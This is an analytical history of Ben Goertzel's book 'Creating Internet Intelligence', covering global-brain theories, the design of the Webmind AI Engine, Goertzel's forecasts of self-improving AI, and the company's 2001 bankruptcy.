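# Ben Goertzel's "Creating Internet Intelligence" and the Webmind plan for a global brain

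## The book and the idea of a global brain

*Creating Internet Intelligence* (2001) is a book by Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. Goertzel argues that the Internet will become a thinking system, and he recommends steps engineers can take to bring this about. His argument belongs to a wider body of thought about the "global brain", an intelligence that arises when the world's people, computers and networks work as one system. Some writers expected such a brain to emerge on its own from ordinary use of the Web, but Goertzel wanted to build a general AI program and release it on the Internet. His New York company, Webmind Inc., tried to write that program between 1997 and 2001.

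Kluwer Academic/Plenum published Goertzel's book on the last day of 2001 with a copyright date of 2002, so references to it carry either year. According to his curriculum vitae, he took a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in Philadelphia, then held posts in mathematics in Las Vegas, computer science in New Zealand and psychology in Western Australia, before founding Webmind, at first called Intelligenesis, in 1997. He sent the text to the publisher in 2000. His time at Webmind ended in March 2001, and in April he wrote an essay about taking the company bankrupt. By September he had returned to academia, at a university in New Mexico, so the book, a report on the firm's work in progress, came out after the firm had failed. The abstract of the last chapter, *An Initial Architecture for Internet Intelligence* (2002), still describes him and his fellow engineers as "consciously, carefully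 building right now" what he calls the Intelligent Internet.

The book grew out of *Wild Computing*, a manuscript that Goertzel wrote between March 1997 and March 1999 and put on his website. Five of the manuscript's nine chapter titles reappear almost unchanged in the published book. In a review, Carl Henning Reschke (2005) explained Goertzel's phrase "wild computing" as meaning populations of software agents that live on the Internet and together make up one large computer.

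After an opening chapter, the book's other fourteen chapters fall into three parts. "Mind as Network" covers the definition of intelligence, the philosophy of mind, and complexity and emergence. It ends with the psynet model, Goertzel's theory that a mind is a network of small agents that recognise patterns in, transform and create one another. "Reconceptualizing the Internet" treats the Internet as a single computer and as an economy, and ends with chapter 9, on the global brain. "Building Internet Minds and Worlds" covers how agents should exchange knowledge, a platform for running them on many machines, the AI program itself and its commercial uses. Goertzel came to the global brain through his theory of mind, whereas most of the other people in this story started from society.

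### Where the idea came from

The comparison of society to a living body goes back at least to Aristotle. The nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer made it the foundation of his sociology but did not extend it to the mind. He wrote that an animal's consciousness is concentrated in one small part of its body, while consciousness in a society is diffuse. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) credits two other lines of thought with supplying the mind missing from Spencer's account. In the 1930s, the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet and the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a universal store of knowledge that anyone could consult from an armchair. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth in which humanity would achieve spiritual union.

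Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the term "global brain" in a 1982 book. He thought that human society was nearing a threshold of size and complexity beyond which it would become a conscious whole, and he put more faith in meditation than in computers to bring this about. Joël de Rosnay, a French systems theorist, came to a similar idea by studying the flows of matter, energy and information through the world economy, and called the resulting creature the "cybiont". The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress applied the idea to the Internet. Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, defined the global brain as a network of people and computers from which higher levels of information processing can emerge. Mayer-Kress reasoned that a complex system jumps to a new level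 of organisation once it has enough parts and they communicate fast enough. He compared the brain's ten billion neurons with the nearly ten billion people who would soon live on Earth.

That argument is weak, as Heylighen says. The usual estimate for the brain is closer to a hundred billion neurons, and even if the numbers matched, nobody had explained how or why a new level would appear.

The best attempt at an explanation came from Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). His central concept is the metasystem transition, the change by which things that were wholes become parts of a larger whole. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and his colleague Cliff Joslyn define it as the creation of a new system S′ that unites some number of copies of a system S, possibly with variations, and also contains a mechanism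 for controlling them. The classic example is cells becoming animals. At first the control mechanism only held the cells together. Later transitions produced specialised cells, then tissues and organs, with hormones and nerves governing the whole.

Each transition also brings a new kind of activity, and Turchin wrote this as a formula:

control of A = A′

Here A is the activity of the former top level and A′ is the activity of the new level above it. Control of position is movement, control of movement is the simple reflex, and, further up, control of associating is human thinking and control of human thinking is culture. The formula lets an observer spot a transition without knowing the structure of the systems involved. It also applies to machines. A calculator carries out arithmetic, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and a translator for a language such as Fortran produces the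 program. At the next level people would be the cells, and Turchin expected them to join up through direct connections between their nervous systems.

The definition requires a control mechanism, which makes the comparison with cells harder to sustain. Evolutionary biologists regard such transitions as rare because any cooperative group attracts free riders, members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels and Turchin's most active follower, admits that none of the other global-brain theorists had dealt with the problem. His own answer, worked out with the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that shared culture provides the control. Close-knit groups press minorities to conform, a free rider is usually a minority of one, and groups with cooperative rules outcompete the rest. Global communication then extends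 the group to include more people.

This is a reasonable account of why large numbers of people might cooperate, but it gives no reason to think the result would be intelligent. Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen had a separate and much more concrete proposal for how intelligence could arise, which Heylighen describes in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000). In the brain, a connection grows stronger when two neurons fire in close succession. On their "learning web", when a user visits two pages in quick succession, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears if there was none. Links that nobody reinforces are no longer shown. The network comes to mirror the associations its users make, without anyone having designed it to.

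The Singularity, as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term, is the point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict what follows, usually because AI is improving itself. Heylighen saw a similarity, since a global brain clever enough to improve its own thinking would also bring a wholly different regime. Goertzel went further. In the manuscript he had ranked the coming change alongside the emergence of tools, language or civilisation, but in *Creating Internet Intelligence* he ranked it above them, because it would lead to "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it".

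### Two disputes in Brussels

Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group in 1996, and its mailing list drew in Turchin, Russell, de Rosnay and Mayer-Kress. The group's first workshop, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain*, met at the Free University of Brussels from 3 to 5 July 2001. The organisers limited attendance to thirty and hoped to agree on a general definition. When Goertzel interviewed Heylighen for H+ Magazine ten years later, he recalled two disagreements. Some participants thought the global brain already existed in 2001 in roughly the sense it ever would, while others expected a sharp transition still to come. Some also thought it would arise unplanned from general technical and social development, while others thought a particular group would have to engineer it.

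The Global Brain Institute keeps the abstracts of the talks online. In his, de Rosnay argued for a sharp transition, using a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman in which buttons are scattered on a floor and random pairs are tied together with thread. Only small clusters form at first, but when the ratio of threads to buttons reaches 0.5, most of the buttons suddenly join into one giant cluster. De Rosnay replaced the buttons with websites and the threads with links, and predicted "a new form of macrolife". But he assumed an average of 50 links per site, a hundred times the critical ratio, so by his own figures the giant cluster must have formed well before he spoke. The model also doesn't establish whether a giant cluster thinks.

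Goertzel took the engineering side in the second dispute, and his talk presented his company's program as the "cortex" of the global brain. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin gave him some indirect support. Hibbard noted that larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, which keeps the average distance between neurons at about 2.6 steps. People cannot add connections like this, since a person can know only about 200 others well. Hibbard therefore argued that machines must become the global brain's largest nodes if it is to keep growing, and he wanted their designers to give them values that promote human happiness. But Stephan Bugaj, Goertzel's colleague at Webmind, expected augmented humans to come before smart machines.

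Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University argued that the Internet as a whole cannot become a brain, though parts of it might. His reason was that brains evolve in units that replicate, vary and undergo selection as wholes, and there is no population of Internets competing to survive. This is a strong objection to the view that a global brain will simply emerge. His case against designing one deliberately is weaker, because he only predicted that such efforts would probably fail and produce just a computer.

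### Heylighen's alternative

Heylighen told Goertzel in the H+ Magazine interview that he stood "nicely in the middle" of both disputes, but he took a definite position on what the global brain is made of. He defined it as the collective intelligence of all people on the planet together with their computers, sensors and other artefacts, to the extent that these help process information. In his account, when a person or a society needs to do something and does not know how, the global brain suggests approaches, and its suggestions improve until they far surpass what any individual intelligence could offer. He argued that it cannot turn against people as a separate machine might, because people are its components. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, he compares it to a market, which has side effects that nobody wants but would cease to exist if everyone stopped trading.

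Goertzel also expected the global brain to arrive through growth along an S-curve, not an explosion. Growth would be nearly exponential at first, then steady, then level off. He suspected that the steady phase had begun around 2000 because people were already too overwhelmed by change to keep innovating faster, though he called this evidence "decidedly subjective". He accepted the idea of the Singularity as a near-term passage to a much higher level of intelligence if it meant the global brain, but not if it meant the arrival of autonomous superintelligent computers.

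Heylighen's best argument concerns data. Goertzel expected someone, possibly his own team, to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of problems as a person can, on a fairly modest network of computers. Connecting it to the global brain would then transform the global brain. Heylighen replied that real intelligence develops only through constant interaction with a complex environment, and that a system can solve more problems when this interaction has more bandwidth. In practice, he argued, maximising bandwidth means using every sensor and effector in the world, which are mostly people with smartphones. He thought a local AGI cut off from all this could solve few real-life problems, however good its design, and he considered where the program ran a hardware detail. His example was Watson, IBM's question-answering system. IBM advertised its machines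 and software, but he doubted that Watson would be much use without the mass of text that millions of people had written.

Goertzel did not think Watson was a fair test because it looked up answers, whereas an AGI would feed what it read into its own thinking, question it, and arrive at ideas unlike anything in its sources. He expected such minds to dominate the global brain and finally outgrow its human part, having used it as an incubator, though he conceded that nobody knew for sure. Still, he and Heylighen both wanted to use the Net's data and thought AGI would be useful. They differed over which would contribute more. Heylighen volunteered that his forecasting record was mixed. In 1996 he had more or less predicted recommendation systems and mobile access to the Net, but he had missed wikis and expected far more of a Web organised by formal logic than it delivered.

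### Sanity and freedom

In the late 1990s, the mailing list argued about whether a global brain would be good for the people in it, and Goertzel reproduced much of the exchange in *Wild Computing*. Russell began the discussion. By his count, human society already showed 18 of the 19 characteristics of a living organism, lacking only reproduction, so he took the global brain's development for granted and asked whether it would be sane. He feared it would not be. He compared self-centred, materialistic civilisation to cancer cells, which have lost their relation to the whole and flourish at its expense. In his view, the global brain had turned malignant before it was fully developed, and only a change in individual consciousness could cure it. Turchin largely agreed, and his "optimistic scenario" was a calamity bad enough to force drastic change but mild enough to leave survivors.

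Mayer-Kress thought the cancer comparison was confused, because a global brain is by definition a coherent structure and a cancer is a failure of coherence. He argued that every subsystem looks after itself until its ties to the others are strong enough that it does better by supporting the larger system, as citizens do when they pay taxes. In a world with a global brain, Brazil would find that keeping the rainforest was better for its own economy. But he added that this requires communication strong enough for the system to detect and suppress violations of its rules.

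Paulo Garrido, writing on a related list, objected to this kind of arrangement. If society is an organism with a brain, he wrote, "most probably we should KILL such a being." He saw society as a tool for enlarging the power and freedom of individuals, and argued that an organism has to restrict what its components, in this case human beings, can do. He would spare only a system that enlarged freedom for everyone. Mayer-Kress's reply to Russell does nothing to ease this fear, since its solution to selfishness is to demote people from the top level of the hierarchy.

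Goertzel treated sanity as an engineering problem. He considered a mind insane if its parts held incompatible models of the world, so the test for a global brain is whether its components understand one another. People and AI agents would build the global brain while it ran and could repair faults as they appeared, whereas people can repair a human brain only crudely. The main danger he saw was that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. His definition of sanity concerns only harmony among the parts, so a system could pass the test and still leave its human members with no say, which was Garrido's complaint. Goertzel answered only that freedom is hard to assess, because every large social change removes some freedoms and brings others.

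In 2011, Goertzel was more worried about the global brain's effect on freedom. Heylighen argued in H+ Magazine that the global brain would give people as much freedom as they wanted, just as search engine users can take the first result or scroll on. Goertzel objected that a coherent system with goals would act on a person's unconscious differently from a chaotic environment, and that people might feel just as free under such a system but be less so. Heylighen answered that people already absorb nearly all their beliefs from culture without noticing, and that a global brain could at least record its reasons and show them on request. Goertzel pointed out that Google doesn't do this because its ranking formulas are proprietary, and Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle. Goertzel guessed that the global brain might give more freedom to the few who want it, while encouraging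 habits of mind that leave nearly everyone else not wanting it.

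## Goertzel's case: build a mind, then let it transform the Internet

Goertzel planned to teach his AI program much as one teaches a child, and to let it spread until the Internet became a mind. His fullest account of this plan is the essay *The Webmind AI Engine*, which he dated April 2001, just after Webmind Inc. closed. About two months after the closure, he revised it as *Webmind* (2001), with a more hopeful schedule. *Creating Internet Intelligence* covers much of the same material and, according to Reschke, adds an appendix that specifies the program's language for representing knowledge.

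### What he took for granted

The plan starts from the claim that a mind is a pattern of organisation, which a computer can carry as well as a brain can. As Goertzel put it in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, "a virtual mind is just as good as a physical mind". Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff disagreed, arguing that biological intelligence depends on effects of quantum gravity that no computer can calculate. Goertzel saw no solid evidence for this, though he couldn't rule it out.

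He took a more practical objection seriously. Even if a computer can have a mind, the only ways to make one might be to copy the brain closely or rerun evolution, and nobody in 2001 could do either. Goertzel replied that his team had found a third way, by combining clues from psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy into its own design. His reply depends on that design being right, which only a working program could show.

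He defined intelligence as the ability to "achieve complex goals in a complex environment", which concerns only behaviour. Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee and its director of research, preferred to define intelligence by the conditions a system works under, namely insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's intelligent system has limited computing power and must meet deadlines. It guesses when it cannot be certain, accepts any new knowledge it can express, and reorganises its memory in the light of experience. Goertzel thought any real system that met his own definition would need nearly all of these properties. He suspected that someone could prove this mathematically, but his team did not try.

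Neither definition specifies how complex the goals must be. Version 1.0 of the AI Engine was supposed to converse in simple English, learn its users' preferences, exchange knowledge with other copies of itself, write up its discoveries, tune its own settings, and predict economic and political data from numbers and news. Goertzel admitted that whether this counts as intelligence is subjective, but he thought it did. He set aside the Turing test, which a program passes by conversing like a human, because a program without a human body has no reason to imitate a human. He proposed a loose test instead, that most intelligent people, including computer scientists, should find the program intelligent and self-aware.

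Goertzel intended the Internet to be the environment in which the program learned. Critics told him that text and numbers were not enough for a mind and that it would need eyes and ears. He attributed this objection to "plain old anthropomorphism", though he conceded that it might be right. He thought that matching numbers with text would do for the program what matching sight with sound does for people.

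According to Goertzel and Goertzel's *Webmind's Digital Environment*, he at first expected to need some kind of biological computer that grew its own memory, but he found that the technology was decades away. In the essay from about 1996, Goertzel wrote that the best computers were nowhere near as powerful as a chicken's brain. He argued that building a special machine would not help. If engineers spent three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips of 1996, the finished machine would match only 25,000 of the best chips of 1999, because chips doubled in speed every eighteen months. The Web avoided this problem because its owners upgraded it all the time. On this view, only the Net was big enough to be the mind, and each Web page could act as something like a cluster of neurons, with each link as a synapse.

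By 2001 Goertzel thought that a few dozen powerful PCs could run most of the program. The exceptions were real-time conversation, which would probably need a supercomputer, and one kind of learning, which would need vastly more computing power but could run slowly in the background. The mind could now fit in a room, and the Internet would supply it with text and spare processors. Goertzel still concluded that the Internet as a whole would become a mind, but his original reason no longer held, so he needed a new one.

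### Why a mind that forgets has to reason

In the book's chapter *The Psynet Model of Mind* (2002), Goertzel explains why he needed his own theory. We can use philosophy to explain what it means to call the Internet a mind, and complexity science to explain it more rigorously, but neither is detailed enough for an engineer to build from. He started with the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, whose single "law of mind" held that ideas spread and affect related ideas.

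In the psynet model, some agents, which Goertzel also called actors, look for patterns in the outside world and in one another, and create new agents to represent what they find. Agents pass attention to related agents. A thought or a feeling is a group of agents that keep regenerating one another. These groups form a hierarchy, from general to specific, and also a looser web of associations that the system keeps revising. Some agents look for patterns in the mind as a whole, and these agents make up its self. Most of the intelligence lies in the relations among agents, since each one alone may be quite stupid.

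Agents that create agents will soon fill any memory, so a mind has to forget. In Goertzel's example, a mind that has seen many birds fly can keep the generalisation "birds fly" and throw away the sightings. He called a pattern "grounded" to the extent that the mind still holds examples of it, so forgetting leaves few patterns fully grounded.

Suppose the mind needs to know whether birds can fall. If it had kept every observation, it could look for a falling bird among them without reasoning. But it may have discarded those memories or never seen a bird fall. It still has two generalisations, that birds fly and that flying objects can fall, and from these it can conclude that birds can fall. For Goertzel, the main purpose of reasoning is to take a mind from patterns it can no longer fully support with examples to new patterns of the same sort.

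This is a good account of why a finite mind needs inference. It also shows a risk, because a mind that has thrown away its evidence cannot go back and check it. If it kept the rule "birds fly" but forgot that penguins don't, it would draw false conclusions. The AI Engine's inference rules used an uncertain logic, which at least lets a system treat "birds fly" as mostly true.

Forgetting had two other roles in the theory. If a mind discards its weakest patterns first, the surviving agents evolve by a kind of natural selection. And because most incoming information is soon forgotten, the mind needs a short-term memory where it can quickly examine that information from many angles. This memory has to be small because a set of N items has 2^N possible groupings, so seven items can form 128 groups, while thirty can form more than a billion.

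### How the AI Engine was to work

The AI Engine implemented the theory's agents as four kinds of software object. Nodes stood for whole things, such as a text, a concept, a series of numbers or a procedure. Links stood for relations between nodes, such as similarity or logical implication. Stimuli carried attention from one object to another, and wanderers travelled among the nodes and built new links. The design had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link, and it ran on a base layer the team called the Mind OS.

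The central part of the program ran several processes over the same network. One process spread activation along the links, using a variant of neural network mathematics. Another calculated each node's importance from its activation and how useful it had recently been, and this importance set the node's share of processor time. Processes called wanderers picked pairs of nodes and compared their links. If the nodes for "sparrow" and "robin" both had links to "wings" and "nest", for example, a wanderer could add a similarity link between them. A reasoning process looked for logical relations between important nodes that it had not examined lately. Other processes merged or split nodes to produce new concepts. When memory ran short, the program removed unimportant nodes first.

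Procedures had their own nodes, which Goertzel called schemas. Each was a small program that the AI Engine used to do something, such as read a file or direct its own thinking. To learn a new schema, the system first looked for an important goal that it kept failing to meet in some situation. It used inference to judge how well its existing schemas served that goal. It then assembled new ones at random from parts that had worked for similar goals, chose pairs of the more successful schemas, and crossed and mutated them. Goertzel compared this to genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, with logical inference added to guide the breeding. Schema learning used by far the most computing power of any part of the design.

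Goertzel expected the finished engine to start as an immature mind, "Baby Webmind". Its world would be a database of files and a few dozen operations it could perform on them. Its teachers would talk to it in a chat window and press buttons to reward or punish it. Its main goal would be to raise a number representing its own happiness, which went up when the people around it were happy, when it discovered something interesting and when someone pressed the reward button. Goertzel planned to adjust this definition of happiness by hand as the system developed, and to automate the adjustments later.

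### The Internet in three layers

Principia Cybernetica Web lists Goertzel with Heylighen and Bollen as the first researchers to propose concrete methods for making the Internet intelligent. Goertzel's method relied on AI programs, while Heylighen and Bollen relied on the habits of the Web's human users. He planned how these programs would fit into the Net over the following five years.

Client computers in homes and offices formed the outermost layer. Some would just use the intelligent Internet without contributing to it. Others would run Webworld, a cut-down relative of the AI Engine that needed only one processor and could work over a slow connection. An AI Engine would send Webworld demanding work that wasn't urgent, chiefly schema learning and some language learning, to be divided among thousands or even millions of machines. These machines would exchange agents as well as messages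 with one another and with AI Engines. The revised essay compares this to Napster, which shared music files between users' computers, and SETI@home, which used idle PCs to search for signals from alien civilisations. Goertzel claimed that Webworld was more complex and powerful than either.

In the book's chapter on the platform, *Webworld* (2002), Goertzel and Bugaj describe it as a home for artificial life, with programs that move about and interact but cannot reason in complex ways or use language well. They compare the aim to making an artificial animal, whereas the AI Engine was meant to be closer to a person.

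Commercial servers stood between the clients and the AI, handling tasks such as online payments and warehouse stock. Clusters of AI servers were at the centre, each cluster a separate mind. Some would be copies of Goertzel's program, and the rest would come from other developers. General-purpose clusters would rent out their intelligence to commercial servers, while a company as large as Yahoo might keep its own cluster. Together the clusters would "drive" the Net, handing problems to the client machines and advising the commercial servers in real time.

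The AI servers would need a common language, and Goertzel's team had designed one called KNOW for communication between AI Engines. It is a formal language close to the program's own nodes and links. His sample translation of "John gives the book to Mary" begins with the line `give John Mary book1 (1.0 0.9)`, in which "give" is the link and the names are nodes. The numbers presumably represent how true the statement is and the system's confidence in it. A second line identifies book1 as a book, and a third names John as its author, which is odd because the English sentence doesn't mention who wrote it.

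### From many minds to one

Goertzel thought two metasystem transitions still had to follow before this arrangement became a global brain. He used Turchin's term loosely, for the point at which a whole comes to dominate its parts, and he judged this by asking which level gives the simplest explanation. What happens in a puddle full of single-celled paramecia is easiest to explain by looking at individual cells, while an animal is usually easier to explain by starting from the whole body, even though a sufficiently patient observer could explain everything cell by cell.

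In 2001 people still explained events on the Internet by pointing to particular websites, viruses or shopping programs. Goertzel predicted that AI programs working for companies, governments and individuals would come to interact so intensively that nobody could understand any part of the Internet without referring to the whole. The Internet would then be a global Web mind. He expected it to end the traditional economy. Buyers and sellers would negotiate directly, helped by AI predictions, and the only middlemen left would be those who dealt in information.

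This is the weakest step in his case. A traffic jam passes his test despite having no mind, because its slow drift backwards along a motorway is much easier to describe as a wave than car by car. Turchin's own definition is stricter, since it requires a mechanism that controls the parts. Goertzel had seen the difficulty in the earlier essay, where he wrote that an arbitrary population of intelligent agents would no more form a Web mind than randomly wired pieces of cortex would form a working brain. Inside the AI Engine, the shared network of nodes and links was supposed to provide the necessary organisation. Between the engines, the plan offers a common language and a way to hand out work, which would be enough for a market but perhaps not for a mind. Goertzel described the result as "something halfway between a society of AI's and an emergent mind".

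In the other transition, people would fuse with the global Web mind. In the earlier essay, this resembles the roboticist Hans Moravec's proposal that people will copy their minds into computers, except that they would enter an alien intelligence and partly merge with one another there. By 2001 Goertzel was describing more familiar steps: every appliance would connect to the intelligent Net, and an AI system would link each thought a person expressed to what others had said or were likely to say. He describes the book's last chapter as being about the "Intelligent Internet" that comes before this transition.

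The book's phrase "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it" refers to the global brain that this fusion would produce. In the same sentence, Goertzel says that life as we know it will also become obsolete, in favour of "a new and more flexible and powerful order of being". He was describing a merger of people and machines, not a war between them, but he doesn't say in that sentence how much of any particular person would survive it.

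### Four steps to the Singularity

Goertzel also thought that his program could set off the Singularity, and he gave the most likely sequence of events:

1. Someone, most likely his own team, creates a fairly intelligent AI that people can teach and talk to.
2. People teach it about programming languages, algorithms and data structures.
3. It learns to write and improve simple programs.
4. Once it has enough experience of software engineering, mathematics and AI, it begins to improve itself.

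The last step needed no new principle in Goertzel's design, because the AI Engine was itself a very large procedure and improving it was a special case of schema learning. The system could represent its own Java code as a schema, reason about it, and cross and mutate it like any other. To do this well, it would need a clear picture of what the code did. Goertzel hoped to get that from a Java supercompiler, a tool for analysing and optimising programs, which friends of his were developing at another company. He also wanted people to write out knowledge about algorithms in Mizar, a formal language for mathematics, because he suspected that research papers would be harder for the system to read than they looked.

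Goertzel contrasted this sequence with the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute to help bring about the Singularity and make sure it went well for humanity. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wanted self-modification much earlier, perhaps as the way to reach a fairly intelligent AI, though he found Yudkowsky's writings not entirely clear on this. Goertzel had looked for a good way to do that but had not found one. He argued that a small program that rewrites itself is easy to make but isn't intelligent, and that waiting for it to become intelligent would be more like repeating the evolution of life than like engineering.

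This is a fair argument against starting with a small program, but it may not apply to Yudkowsky. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), written for a collection that Goertzel co-edited, divides general intelligence into many interdependent, specialised processes on five levels, from code up to deliberation, which is no simpler than Goertzel's picture. The two men also had different concerns about self-improvement. Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" would rewrite its own code except for the part that required it to be friendly to people. Goertzel meant to shape his program's goals through upbringing, which leaves open what would happen to its definition of happiness once the program could edit that too.

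As for speed, he expected the climb to superhuman intelligence to take a few years. He contrasted this with a takeoff lasting minutes, without attributing that view to Yudkowsky. In the revised essay, Goertzel reasoned that each improvement would make the system better at improving itself, which would produce exponential growth. In symbols, if I is the system's intelligence and its rate of growth is kI, then

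I(t) = I(0)e^(kt)

and intelligence doubles every 0.69/k years. Goertzel admitted that he did not know the exponent and was guessing at years rather than hours. The formula also assumes that k stays constant, so that improvements get no harder to find relative to the system's ability to find them. His own case against small self-modifying programs gives a reason to doubt this. He had argued that real intelligence needs a big, intricate program, and that such programs are difficult to understand and improve.

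### The timetable

Goertzel was unusually willing to date his forecasts. Those below come from his April 2001 essay. He mostly gave intervals, so the dates in the last column are counted forward from that month.

| Forecast | When he expected it | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Webmind's first moderately intelligent conversations | "sometime in the year 2002" | 2002 |
| First version of the AI Engine | within 18–24 months | by October 2002 to April 2003 |
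| A version competitive with humans overall | within a couple of years of the first version | about 2004–2005 |
| Ability to rewrite its own source code | within another couple of years of the first version | about 2004–2005 |
| A version dramatically smarter than humans | within a few more years | late 2000s |
| Global Web mind | no more than ten years | by 2011 |

He was more confident about some of these predictions than others, and not always the ones you would expect. He wrote that there "may be" a version that rivals humans but that there would "probably" be one dramatically smarter, although the second can hardly arrive without the first. He bet on ten years for the global Web mind because it would be "cowardly not to give an estimate". In the earlier essay he had given the Net a couple of decades to grow into a mature mind.

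The revised essay changes the estimate for the first version to between 9 and 24 months. It is hard to see why the lower figure should have halved, since the company no longer existed and the team was redesigning the core of the program and had not yet decided whether to start again with new code. In the book, Goertzel (2002) makes fun of the prophet's role by picturing himself as a "long-haired guru atop the virtual mountain". But the early dates were also part of an appeal for money. Both versions of the essay make them depend on new funding, which he wanted before the people who understood the AI Engine left.

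## What Webmind built, how it was received and what followed

Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001, having spent about $20 million without finishing the program it existed to build. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) gave a long and often funny account of what had gone wrong and was frank about his mistakes. But he was still looking for investors, so his opinion of how close the team had come to a thinking machine deserves some caution.

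### Paying for a mind

In 1994 Goertzel wrote a program based on the psynet model, but it did little except use up the computer's memory. In late 1996 Lisa Pazer, who had left her job as a Wall Street analyst to look after her children and write fiction, found Goertzel's online writing about the global brain. Early the next year he moved from Australia to the United States to start a company with her. The company had no seed money until early 1998, when Pazer's family put in enough for a few months.

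The founders did not have enough time to build a mind, so they needed a product to sell in the meantime. Pazer had noticed that the analysts who worked with numbers and the analysts who read the news sat in separate rooms, and she wanted software that did both jobs. This software became the Webmind Market Predictor. An early trade-press report by John Rogers gives the company's test results. The developers took five trading models that used only numerical indicators and added data that Webmind had extracted from text. Profitability rose by between 300% and more than 1,100%, and the share of winning trades rose from 57% to about 84%.

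These extraordinary numbers are hard to interpret. A 1,100% rise in profit is not much if the original profit was tiny. The improved models also made far fewer trades, which leaves more room for luck, and Rogers does not report whether the developers tested them on data they had not already used. Customers were also doubtful. Goertzel found that a better way to predict the markets is almost impossible to sell, because the field is full of frauds and of clever people who have fooled themselves. By 2001 the Market Predictor was running one small hedge fund. Webmind Inc. said in its notice of impending bankruptcy that the system had made a healthy profit during the crash.

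The company had more luck with sorting text, though not at first. In 1999 it tried using the Market Predictor to pick out the best messages from financial message boards, but messages that help predict a share price aren't always worth reading. A hundred messages reading "Microsoft sucks" may be useful for prediction but not to a reader. The team then built the Webmind Classification System, which sorted documents by topic, or sorted messages about a company into bullish and bearish. It won a few customers, including the US office of a Swiss bank. Goertzel claimed 98% accuracy for it, against 40–60% for other products, but he doesn't say on what task. If the task was telling bullish messages from bearish ones in equal numbers, random guessing would be about 50% accurate, similar to the figures he gives for other products.

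Neither product ran on the full AI Engine. The Engine's main contribution was a set of rules about how words and concepts relate, a sort of automatic thesaurus, which the company's search and classification software used to index documents. So the work Goertzel cared about most earned almost nothing, and he depended on investors who shared his vision or liked a gamble. In 1998, a Wall Street Journal column by Tom Petzinger brought in money from readers. A Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999, and one of its partners pitched Webmind to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". He told them that if the company failed, they could at least say they had been in on an interesting swindle.

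Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, became chief executive that year and brought in his own money and his friends'. The staff grew to 130. Sixty of them were in Brazil, under the programmer Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel had hired him as a 21-year-old student after Pennachin offered to work for a month without pay.

Webmind then lost its customers and investors in the dot-com crash. Internet companies that had shown interest in its products began laying off staff. An overseas media company withdrew from a funding deal after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement round fell through when one of the investors was involved in a minor scandal. According to the bankruptcy notice, the media company pulled out while arranging to wire the money. The notice doesn't mention the replacement round. Most of the Brazilian programmers had little idea of the trouble until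 they learned by e-mail that it was their last day.

Goertzel blamed some of this on bad luck, but he thought a better-prepared company would have survived it. Webmind had marketed its products poorly. Its engineers had spent weeks or months helping customers with their data before anyone thought of charging for the work, and it had no good way of turning pieces of the AI code into products. He wished he had asked for five years of funding in 1998, as chip designers sometimes do. He thought a company could survive slow progress on AI, and pointed to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic, which had kept going since 1984 despite producing little.

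The crash explains why Webmind closed when it did. But the company had large debts and small revenues, and Goertzel himself says that bankruptcy was a danger from the start. In a calmer market he might never have raised the money to hire 130 people. By then the AI Engine also had serious problems that the crash did not cause.

### What version 0.5 could and could not do

Goertzel began writing the AI Engine in Java in April 1997. By 1999 the growing variety of agents was straining the code, and the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch. Goertzel gave the job to Pennachin's group, which did most of it between the autumn of 1999 and early 2000.

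The team had the most trouble with language. They had wanted the program to learn it by finding patterns in texts, but this worked badly, so they turned to databases of grammatical rules written by linguists. Goertzel saw this as a stopgap, and it pushed him towards raising the program like a child. This "Baby Webmind" would understand a sentence about moving to a new house by comparing it with moving files between directories. In April 2001 he admitted that this part did not work yet.

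Version 0.5, which the team completed at the start of 2001, was the first to contain all the modules. It ran across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links, but it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of parameters, numbers that had to be set by hand or by experiment. Some controlled how speculative the program's inferences were, others how loosely it associated ideas or how its machines shared work. A good value for one could depend on the values of others. Even 100 parameters with only two settings each allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, so the team could try only a tiny fraction of them. The system was too slow even for the experiments that a sensible search required. The team was also still debugging it, which made it hard to tell a mistake in the code from a bad setting.

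One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the critical parts of the program's thinking in about 5,000 lines of C. The Java version had more than 750,000 lines, but most of that code handled chores such as passing messages between machines and reading files, and the team still needed it. Goertzel said experiments suggested that the planned redesign would make the program several orders of magnitude faster, which would be enough to begin teaching it. He gave no timings for the new core.

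The team had therefore shown that the modules could run together, but the combined system was too slow to use and there was no demonstration that it could think. Goertzel said they had been unable to test all of its processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations, although his theory held that intelligence comes from the combination. He called the program three-quarters finished and compared it to a rocket that needed only its nosecone. He was estimating how much of the design had been coded, without knowing whether the design was right.

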